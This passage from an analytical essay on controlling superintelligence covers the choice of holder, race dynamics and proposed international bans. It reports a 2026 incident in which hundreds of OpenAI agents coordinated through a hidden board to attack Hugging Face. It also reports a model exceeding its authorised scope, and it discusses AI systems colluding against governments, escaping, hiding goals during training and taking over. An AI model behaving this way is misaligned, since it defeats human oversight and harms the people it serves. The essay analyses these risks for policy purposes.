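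It also reveals a tension in the safeguards against a coup. Forethought wants models that refuse to help their holder seize power. Aguirre points out that a chatbot that declines to design a poison is already disobeying an explicit instruction, even when the instruction comes from the company's own employee. The company chose that refusal and can train it away, so it can still change the system's goals. A refusal that no holder could remove would protect much better against tyranny, but it would also mean that nobody controlled the system, at least on that subject.

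### The incidents of 2026

The best-known evidence against control is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part, out of a group of about 1,200. The agents in this group were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. METR thought the attackers' main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

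The result is mixed when measured against Aguirre's five properties. The boundaries between the agents and around the evaluation failed. OpenAI was also slow to understand what had happened. According to its technical report, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. But it then moved to contain them. The agents pursued a narrow aim by means nobody had authorised, and nothing suggests that they wanted power over anyone. This is, on a small scale, the behaviour that the argument about instrumental goals predicts.

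The incident also raises a problem for plans that use AI to supervise AI, which work best if the supervisor and the supervised system don't cooperate against the people in charge. Hundreds of supposedly separate agents found a way to coordinate without anyone telling them to. None of them was a supervisor, so this doesn't show that supervisors would join in, but it makes it unsafe to assume they wouldn't.

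In September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in. GPT-6 Astra had already shown a similar fault in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests. The shelving is evidence for both sides, because OpenAI could not make the model keep to its limits by the planned date, but it noticed the fault before release and could still choose not to release the model. This control over deployment would give less protection against a system that could do harm from inside the laboratory.

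### How good the experimental evidence is

Incidents are striking but few, and investigators can't repeat them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that might help an AI escape control. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the authors scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote.

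| Property | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several independent demonstrations, mostly under artificial conditions |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
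| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is) | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |

Overall, they judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible", which means that some evidence exists but has serious limitations. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Three of the six authors list the Future of Life Institute among their affiliations, which makes their restrained verdict more persuasive. They also note that they chose studies partly for their influence and that alarming results attract more attention, so the selection probably leaned towards positive findings.

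The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it misses newer evidence. Its cautious rating for persuasion predates Hackenburg's finding that AI outperformed champion debaters. It was also often unclear whether the results of the reviewed experiments would carry over to the real world, but the Hugging Face attack had a real victim.

A more serious limit is that Uuk and colleagues looked only at systems that actively resist control, and left out cases where people hand over decisions bit by bit. Their review therefore tests Aguirre's first argument but has almost no bearing on the slow executive or the pressure to delegate. They also suspect that good evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, because the only fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape is to let it try.

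### What weaker systems can show

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN General Assembly's scientific panel on AI. The panel said that showing people can prevent a critical incident today gives no assurance that they can keep control of more capable systems. This may be slightly too strong, since a developer that could control present models would be in a better position than one that could not. But people learn less from success than from failure, as a small calculation shows.

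Suppose someone thinks present methods have a 50 per cent chance of working on a superintelligence. If they will work, he puts the chance of a year without serious incidents at 90 per cent. If they won't, he still puts it at 70 per cent, because the fault may appear only in stronger systems. A year without serious incidents should then raise his confidence in the methods from 50 to about 56 per cent, while a serious incident should lower it to 25 per cent.

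That assumes a careful developer. If companies are rushing, incidents may be common either way, with a 50 per cent chance each year if the methods will work and 60 per cent if they won't. An incident would then lower his confidence only to about 45 per cent, because it would mostly be evidence that the company was careless. The figures are invented, but the companies of 2026 are racing, so the second set may be nearer the truth. If so, that year's incidents are better evidence for Aguirre's third argument, that competition undermines control, than for the claim that control is impossible.

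Experiments that deliberately create a gap in ability could be more informative. Researchers could have weak models supervise stronger ones and measure how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap widens. They could then extrapolate to larger gaps, but the trend might not hold beyond the range they measured, and a model that was hiding its abilities could distort the measurements.

### What experts believe

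Experts disagree less about the present than about what will happen next. Song and colleagues wrote in the Singapore Consensus that the science of building trustworthy AI did not yet cover all the risks. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. *Who Can Say No?* similarly reports that researchers inside the leading companies consider the science of control inadequate, while others in the industry call for better engineering and independent evaluation rather than a slowdown.

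Opinions about the future range from Yampolskiy's claim that no solution exists to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning, suggests that even the pessimists emphasise different things. It found 14 chains from 12 speakers arguing that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity, but only 6 chains from 4 speakers arguing that the gap in intelligence would by itself make AI uncontrollable. This count of a few dozen arguments is not a survey of the field, but it fits the impression that more people worry about alignment than about the intelligence gap itself. An advance in alignment might satisfy many of those worried about it.

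Irving's position falls between these. He thinks the companies' plans could succeed, but he expects a full superintelligence within two to three years of mid-2026, which leaves little time to find out whether they will.

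## How control and the choice of holder affect each other

Who holds a superintelligence matters unless control is certain to fail. Most people who doubt that people could control one still give control some chance, and the holder matters if it succeeds. The choice of holder can also change that chance, because some arrangements leave more time for safety work than others.

### When control is unlikely

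Let p be the chance that control of the AI holds under a given arrangement, and V the value of the outcome if it does. If loss of control counts as 0, the arrangement's expected value is p × V. In the invented numbers below, an arrangement with many holders has a lower p because the holders race each other, and a higher V because none of them can rule the rest.

| Arrangement | p | V | Expected value | Expected value if p is ten times smaller |
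|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Many holders | 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Nobody builds it | – | – | 20 | 20 |

Dividing both chances by ten still leaves many holders slightly ahead of one, because both products shrink in the same proportion. Not building was the worst option but is now far better than either. The choice of holder stops mattering only at p = 0, when both products are zero. Doubts about control are therefore mainly a reason not to build a superintelligence. With these values, one holder beats not building only if p is above a third, and many holders only if p is above a quarter. The value of 20 for not building applies only if everyone holds back, since a country that stopped alone would still have to live with whatever the others built.

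The choice of holder matters less when control is unlikely. The gap between the two arrangements falls from 2 to 0.2, while raising p by one percentage point under many holders still adds 0.8. A pessimist who could improve either control or the choice of holder, but not both, would usually do better to work on control.

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, William MacAskill similarly calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future would be if humanity avoided it. He puts the chance at 80 per cent or more and thinks the surviving future would probably be less than a tenth as good as it could be. At 80 per cent and a tenth, removing all the risk would raise the expected value by a quarter, while making the surviving future as good as possible would multiply it by ten. In a comment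 on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he said there was more to gain from improving the quality of the future than from reducing the risk as long as the risk was below 90 per cent, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises.

*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* argues that if disaster is the normal outcome, the worlds that escape it will be strange ones. Terrorists might have destroyed the data centres, or civilisation might have collapsed. Shifting power from AI companies to governments looks wise if humanity survives because governments heed early warnings, but foolish if it survives only because they blunder into a nuclear war that happens to halt AI. The surviving world could still look quite ordinary if survival depended on something small, such as the random numbers at the start of one training run. Even so, somebody who puts p at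 4 per cent should generally trust his estimates of V much less than somebody who puts it at 40 per cent.

### What the sum leaves out

Nobody has measured p. Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for loss of control weakly plausible, and they want policymakers to treat that finding as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

Pessimism may also affect the two arrangements differently. Someone who worries mainly about racing might lower p to 0.05 for a single holder but to 0.03 for many holders. The expected values would then be 3 and 2.4, so a single holder would be the better choice.

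Setting the value of losing control at 0 is also an assumption. If 0 stands for extinction, an uncontrolled AI that kept people alive in misery would be worse than 0. If losing control has value L, the expected value is pV + (1 − p)L. With L at −20 and the original values of p, one holder, many holders and not building all score 20. With L at −40, one holder scores 10 and many holders score 8. The worse losing control would be, the stronger the case for not building, and for whichever arrangement makes losing control less likely.

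Outcomes under control can also be worse than extinction. A V of 60 might average an 80 per cent chance of a decent ruler, worth 100, and a 20 per cent chance of a monstrous one, worth −100. If p were 0.5, choosing one holder would carry a 10 per cent chance of the monstrous ruler. Someone who cared most about avoiding the worst outcomes might reject that gamble whatever its average value.

L might also depend on who builds the system. If one developer's uncontrolled AI would treat people better than another's, the choice of developer would matter even at p = 0, when nobody would control the AI.

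### The Manhattan Trap

The sum also leaves out what might happen before anybody finishes a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country that tries to win a race to build one falls into a "Manhattan Trap", named after the Manhattan Project. They start from two assumptions that people who favour racing need, which are that a superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They adopt these assumptions, without defending them, to show that anyone who believes them has strong reasons not to race.

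If an American project would put China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders have good reason to stop it before it succeeds. They might attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in response. In war games about such a race, the states falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and America gains little from racing, but preventing the theft with better security would make force more attractive to China.

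Katzke and Futerman see three ways America could race China to superintelligence without a serious risk of war, each with its own problem. China might not realise what a superintelligence could do, but then America would have no rival to beat. America might hide its progress, but it would have to conceal enormous data centres and the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

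A country that avoided war would still have to control what it had built. If it managed that too, the few people in charge of a system stronger than any army could overpower their own country's institutions, and the race would have destroyed the democracy it was supposed to protect. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, their shorter version of the argument for a general audience, Katzke and Futerman (2025) write that the usual constraints on executive power would become "merely advisory".

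To win, a country has to get past all three of these barriers in turn. For illustration, if it had a 70 per cent chance at each, its chance of getting past all three would be about 34 per cent.

Racing to build a superintelligence can be rational even at poor odds if the alternative looks worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America is 90 per cent confident that it could control a superintelligence, and expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction will go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance. This result depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, holding back means a 2 per cent chance of lost control and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. Holding back is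 then better if losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Katzke and Futerman propose that both countries hold back, which they think both would prefer if each could trust the other to do the same.

The argument that a race would lead to war is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and they note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme. But they think a government might take the risk if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself, as America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

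Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control of it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so if the United States races to beat China, it might provoke China into racing too.

The trap argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who wants America to stay ahead in AI generally, but doesn't expect it to overpower anyone, can reject the first. Katzke and Futerman agree, and treat a general technological lead as a different goal from racing to superintelligence.

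### Is a decisive system the hardest to control?

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they claim it is both more likely and more harmful if a superintelligence would be decisive. The claim about harm is nearly true by definition, because a system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's.

Their claim about likelihood depends on very fast progress, which a decisive advantage would probably require, perhaps with AI doing the research. Methods that controlled one version might then fail on the next, with little time to invent new ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that misaligned systems doing the research could corrupt their successors. It also argues that rapid progress would erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, because those checks work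 only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. If so, faster progress lowers both p and V.

A project could also gain a decisive advantage slowly. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because rivals would have time to respond. But a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips, such as the one Forethought proposes, might hold its rivals back and pull ahead at a manageable pace. Holding rivals back would widen the gap between the coalition's AI and theirs, which its military advantage depends on. Unlike extremely rapid progress, it would not also widen the gap between the coalition's AI and its overseers, which matters more for whether the coalition can control that AI.

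The military advantage might also come from weapons the AI designed but did not operate. If AI made missile interceptors much cheaper, people could in principle build and command them without giving the AI any authority, though hidden flaws in the designs would still be a danger. Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive system to be an autonomous agent, which is plausible if the weapons must react faster than people can.

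An AI's motives also give their claim some support. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would rationally try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success. An AI that could defeat every army would easily meet that condition, while a weaker one might do better by cooperating with people. The claim is therefore sound for a sudden leap in ability, which advocates of racing usually have in mind, but much weaker for a slow advance by a coalition.

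### Level rivals have less time

Keeping several developers at the same level limits what any one can do to the others, but it also means that none can pause without falling behind. Cotra describes this as a tension between preventing one company from gaining too much power and preventing AI from taking over. Similarly, in the formal race model, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

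Suppose the chance of control is 0.3 with no lead, and each month of extra safety work adds 0.05. Suppose also that V is 80 when the rivals are level and falls by 5 for each month of the leader's advantage, because a longer lead makes it easier to dominate everyone else. These figures are again invented.

| Leader's advantage | V | Expected value if it spends the whole lead on safety | Expected value if it spends half |
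|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 months | 70 | 28 | 24.5 |
| 5 months | 55 | 30.3 | 23.4 |
| 10 months | 30 | 24 | 16.5 |

If the leading developer spends its whole lead on safety, a five-month lead is best, and a ten-month lead is no better than none. If it spends only half, the best lead is two months, which is barely better than no lead. The case for letting one developer get ahead therefore depends heavily on how much of its lead it would spend on safety. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that a government trying to beat China would stop to spend its lead on safety.

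Evenly matched rivals could avoid the trade-off by agreeing to slow down together, since none would fall behind the others. Some safeguards also reduce both dangers. An audit that searches a model for a secret loyalty to an executive might also find a harmful goal that nobody planted. Protecting a model's parameters against tampering makes it harder for an employee or a misaligned AI to corrupt the next model.

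### If rival systems made a deal

The hope that many holders would restrain one another assumes that each holder's AI stays loyal to it. Cotra thinks that loyalty could fail. She expects armies to depend on AI for protection from other countries' AI. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training may give them reasons to undermine human control. If the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. This happens in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario she cites.

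Such a deal could benefit both systems, since a war between them might destroy much of what each wanted, and each would be better off without people who could switch it off. But they would have to communicate without being noticed, and each would have to trust the other to keep its promises once humans could no longer stop them. A system that was not yet strong enough to win might get a safer deal from its own government by reporting the plot. The OpenAI agents that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face came from one company and were in the same evaluation, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what rival systems would do.

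Similar training would also make it more likely that both systems were misaligned. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that both are is 25 per cent if their failures are independent, but 50 per cent if they always fail together. Two developers with different methods would therefore give more protection against this risk than ten that all used the same method.

Competition between states could also help an escaped AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send copies of its code to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might accept. If one holder governed the whole world, the AI would have nobody to make that offer to, but no independent system would exist to oppose it either.

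### Better alignment raises the stakes

Aligning a superintelligence with its holder's intentions makes those intentions matter more. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a possible dilemma in which misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, while the people who direct aligned AGI may use it to take power from everyone else. This kind of misuse is possible only if alignment has largely succeeded.

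Raising p, the probability of control, by one percentage point changes the expected value by a hundredth of V, the value of the outcome if the holder has control. That is a gain of 0.8 if V is 80, but a loss of 0.5 if the holder is a tyrant and V is −50. A better holder also matters more when control is likely. Raising V by 10 adds 5 to the expected value if p is 0.5, but only 0.5 if p is 0.05. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to care who will use their work, and people designing institutions have a reason to want alignment to succeed.

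Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this is a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma, because an alignment method could in principle reduce the danger from AI without increasing the danger from its holder. But they think many current methods, and the improvements they can foresee, probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. They put more hope in making systems robust, in methods that restrain an AI whatever its goals, and above all in good governance.

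Uuk and colleagues recommend analyzing misuse separately from loss of control. That is sensible when gathering evidence, because an experiment on whether a model hides its goals doesn't measure the politics of the model's owner. But anyone deciding whether to release an alignment method, or to whom, has to consider both risks.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

All these calculations use loss of control as a fixed baseline for judging human rulers. Tom Davidson argued in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), that a world seized by a person or small group using AI might be worse than one seized by AI itself.

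Davidson first compared an average person with an average AI. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and people still often profit from both. Developers try to reward only good behaviour in an AI, and they can monitor it far more closely than a society monitors its citizens. He considered the models of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

But average people and average AIs don't seize power, so the comparison has to be between those that would. Davidson is less certain about the values of future AI than about human values, and this can reverse the result. Suppose that scores for good values follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for humans, and an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 for AIs. If only those scoring below −20 would take over, the humans who did so would average about −24 and the AIs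 about −36. AIs would be better on average but worse as usurpers. (The numbers are invented, but Davidson drew a graph with this shape.)

He then gave a reason why the graph may be too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect other people's rights and accept correction. An AI might take over because its developers failed to make it accept correction, even though they largely succeeded in giving it good values. So a takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI's values were bad.

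The people most likely to seize power may be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thought less likely in an AI. But a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Davidson leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he warned that future training might rely much more on automated rewards for finishing tasks. That could produce productive but unkind systems that would use the future for things of little value to people.

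His warning is better supported now than when he wrote it. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. This makes the good behavior of chatbots in early 2025 a poor guide to what an AI with power would do, though it doesn't show that such systems would rule cruelly.

In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson replied that the difficulty of alignment might change how likely an AI takeover is without changing how bad it would be. Evhub answered that it changes both, because the same difficulty that leads an AI to seize power also makes its other values worse. Another commenter objected that a clever enough AI would behave well in training whatever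 its goals. Davidson's defenders asked what it would mean for a model to play a kind character in every situation without being kind. The reply was that nobody has tested how a model behaves when it rules the world.

The risk of extinction is the most important reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI with alien goals. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want from power, whether love or fear, requires other people. A dictator's subjects or their descendants might also recover their freedom one day, but extinction is permanent. One participant countered that past conquerors needed followers, whereas a ruler with superintelligent AI could replace everyone he disliked with machines that made better company. Others pointed out that some humans want to make people suffer, and that a ruler who acted on this could create something worse than extinction, which an AI with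 alien goals would have no particular reason to do.

People also disagreed about how far a dictator's cruelty would reach. One person thought it would be worst near the dictator, who would hardly care about distant galaxies. Another expected him to seize the resources of those galaxies too, if only to live longer.

A thief who stole a superintelligence's parameters would probably be a worse ruler than most of the people a careful government might appoint, so poor security makes a human takeover worse relative to an AI takeover. The two may also be hard to tell apart, because a dictator who relied on AI to observe, decide and act might end up with little real control over it.

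How bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover matters when a safeguard reduces one danger but increases the other. Suppose developers train a superintelligence to refuse to help with coups, in a way that no holder can undo. This lowers the chance of a human takeover from 10 to 5 per cent, but it also makes the system harder to correct, which raises the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 12 per cent. If a good outcome is worth 80 and an AI takeover 0, the safeguard is worth having unless a human takeover is worth more than 48. Someone who thinks the most likely dictator is a sadist who never dies would put that value far below zero and favour the safeguard, while someone who expects a dictatorship to soften within a few generations might put it above 48 and oppose the safeguard.

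## Forbidding everyone to build it

People who trust no one to control a superintelligence and people who think no one could keep control of it can both support forbidding everyone to build one. A ban has to cover everyone, because a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

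### Where the line would fall

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify a technical limit or a way to catch violators.

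*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes combining limits on computing power with legal liability. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty. Both proposals rely on counting the arithmetic operations that chips perform for a model. Computation is easier to monitor from a distance than intelligence, because large amounts of it need scarce chips, a lot of electricity and big buildings.

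| | Statement on Superintelligence | Aguirre's limits | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Developing superintelligence | More than 10²⁷ operations in total behind a model's output, or more than 10²⁰ a second | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations |
| Allowed under supervision | Not specified | Models above 10²⁵ operations, which developers must report | Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations |
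| Means of checking | Not specified | Security features in chips, with help from the few companies that make them | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that plays Go brilliantly can do nothing else. Under his proposal, a developer whose system had all three properties to a high degree would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if the developer had been careful, and executives might face personal liability. The rule wouldn't apply if the developer showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. But liability can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to sue it, so Aguirre also wants the limits on computation.

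He would enforce them largely through the chips. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to a signal. It can also block connections to chips outside an approved list, and stop working unless it keeps receiving new licences.

The draft treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, because Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Someone cheating with one unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit.

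These numbers would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after five years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so this is more manageable than it sounds. But a new idea needs no building or power supply that inspectors could find, so this is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check.

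### A dilemma of trust

Whether America and China would respect a ban depends partly on what each would do if it believed the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman use the payoffs below, with America's listed first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma because both countries prefer mutual restraint and would choose it if they trusted each other enough.

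Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races regardless of what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think this payoff should be low because even the winner would have risked starting a war, losing control of the AI and ending its own democracy.

The table also shows how much America must trust China for holding back to be the better choice. If America thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above about 11 per cent. If racing while China holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, America would need to be more than 50 per cent confident. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to win the race, which nobody has measured.

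Some leaders might think winning would be very good. A superintelligence that destroyed American democracy would be a disaster for most Americans, but perhaps not for the president who controlled it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who feared defeat might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

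Inspections could still deter a leader who wanted to win. Suppose complying is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 12, but if the other country detects the cheating early enough to respond, it joins the race and the cheat gets only 1. If the chance of detection that early is d, cheating is worth 12 − 11d on average, which is less than 10 once d is above about 18 per cent. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 12, d would have to be above about 82 per cent. Modest inspections could therefore restrain a government that was mildly tempted to race, but they would have to be very good to restrain one that badly wanted to win.

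### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors would have to find large hidden clusters of chips and work out what the declared ones were being used for. The first task is easier, because big data centres are visible from satellites and only a few factories make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues also propose tracking down the chips already in use through sales records, electricity consumption and surprise inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips.

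Checking what the chips are doing could expose secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a country's other weapons. Katzke and Futerman think countries could mostly avoid this problem by keeping military AI out of the data centres where they train their largest models. They acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computation.

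Enforcing a ban would also become harder if AI did the research. A data centre used this way would be running existing models, as it does when serving customers, so a check that looked only for large training runs would miss it. According to Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that such models would require controls on running models as well as training them, and that these controls would be more intrusive. This is one of their main reasons for wanting a ban early.

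Aguirre's limit on speed would cover some of this activity. But it corresponds to very roughly 100,000 H100s running one AI system, so a large automated research team could operate far below it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. Armies want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without reliable checks each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They expect countries to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project, and a country that expected this would have little reason to try.

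Spies would start by reading the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers could then secretly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, a government could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think defence is impractical because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, while an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

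The threat works only if a government can recognise a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang illustrate runaway AI research with 10,000 copies of one AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. The data centre running them might look like any other from outside. A government could wait too long for clear evidence, or attack a harmless business on suspicion. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying, though they call this idea speculative.

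Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur avoid blame. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault has no new reason to stop, and the saboteur may not know whether the attack worked. Both problems give the saboteur a reason to use methods that nobody could mistake for an accident, which are also the most likely to start a war.

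Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to reduce this danger by stating in advance how they would respond at each stage, and by putting data centres far from cities. These measures would limit misunderstandings and casualties, but a president might still feel compelled to retaliate after a missile attack on his country. Katzke and Futerman treat the prospect of such a war as a reason for countries to agree not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on it to hold countries back even without a treaty. They don't intend the stand-off to last for decades, and expect countries to move towards inspections because they will want to use better AI safely.

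### Who would enforce the ban

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the main enforcers. They would start as the only members of an Executive Council that approved surprise inspections, set overall policy and appointed the head of a technical body. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it. Countries that refused to join could not own chips capable of dangerous work. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

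Under the treaty, people who distrust every possible holder of a superintelligence would still have to trust Washington and Beijing to decide who may train which models. The two governments could restrain each other, but if they agreed to break the treaty, nobody else would be well placed to stop them.

The enforcers would have much less power than the holder of a superintelligence. They could enter buildings, withhold chips and halt training runs, which is a great deal of power over one industry, but this would not give them a workforce, an army or a way to outthink their opponents. They would need human inspectors, who could refuse orders or talk to journalists. Their mistakes would also be easier to correct, because a developer could restart a training run that was wrongly stopped, while a seizure of power might be impossible to undo. Several governments could also share the authority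 through signed permissions like Bostrom's keys for data centres, which Aguirre also suggests.

This comparison is most reassuring while dangerous training needs enormous data centres. If the computation required kept falling threefold a year, a job that takes 16 H100 chips today would take less than a tenth of one chip in five years. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, that nobody knows whether monitoring them is possible, and that doing so would be morally undesirable. Enforcement would then have to be closer to the pervasive policing that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might require. A successful ban on research would prevent this fall in computing requirements, but it would mean watching scientists as well as buildings.

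Enforcement would also have to succeed almost every time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and the world has survived. If a single superintelligence can be decisive or uncontrollable, one violator would be enough to defeat the ban. A small country might give in to sanctions, but trying to stop a nuclear power could risk the kind of war the ban was meant to prevent.

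The enforcers might also be tempted to cheat. They would still have their chips, and they would know from their inspections how far behind everyone else was. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might therefore be able to build a superintelligence soon after leaving the treaty. Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them could delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips partly because they thought governments would be more likely to accept this.

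They also admit that governments could misuse the monitoring to oppress people, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because, if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong reply to someone who fears a dictator and expects alignment to succeed, but a weaker one to someone who expects AI to spread slowly through many companies and countries. In that case, the ban would concentrate power to prevent a monopoly that might never have arisen.

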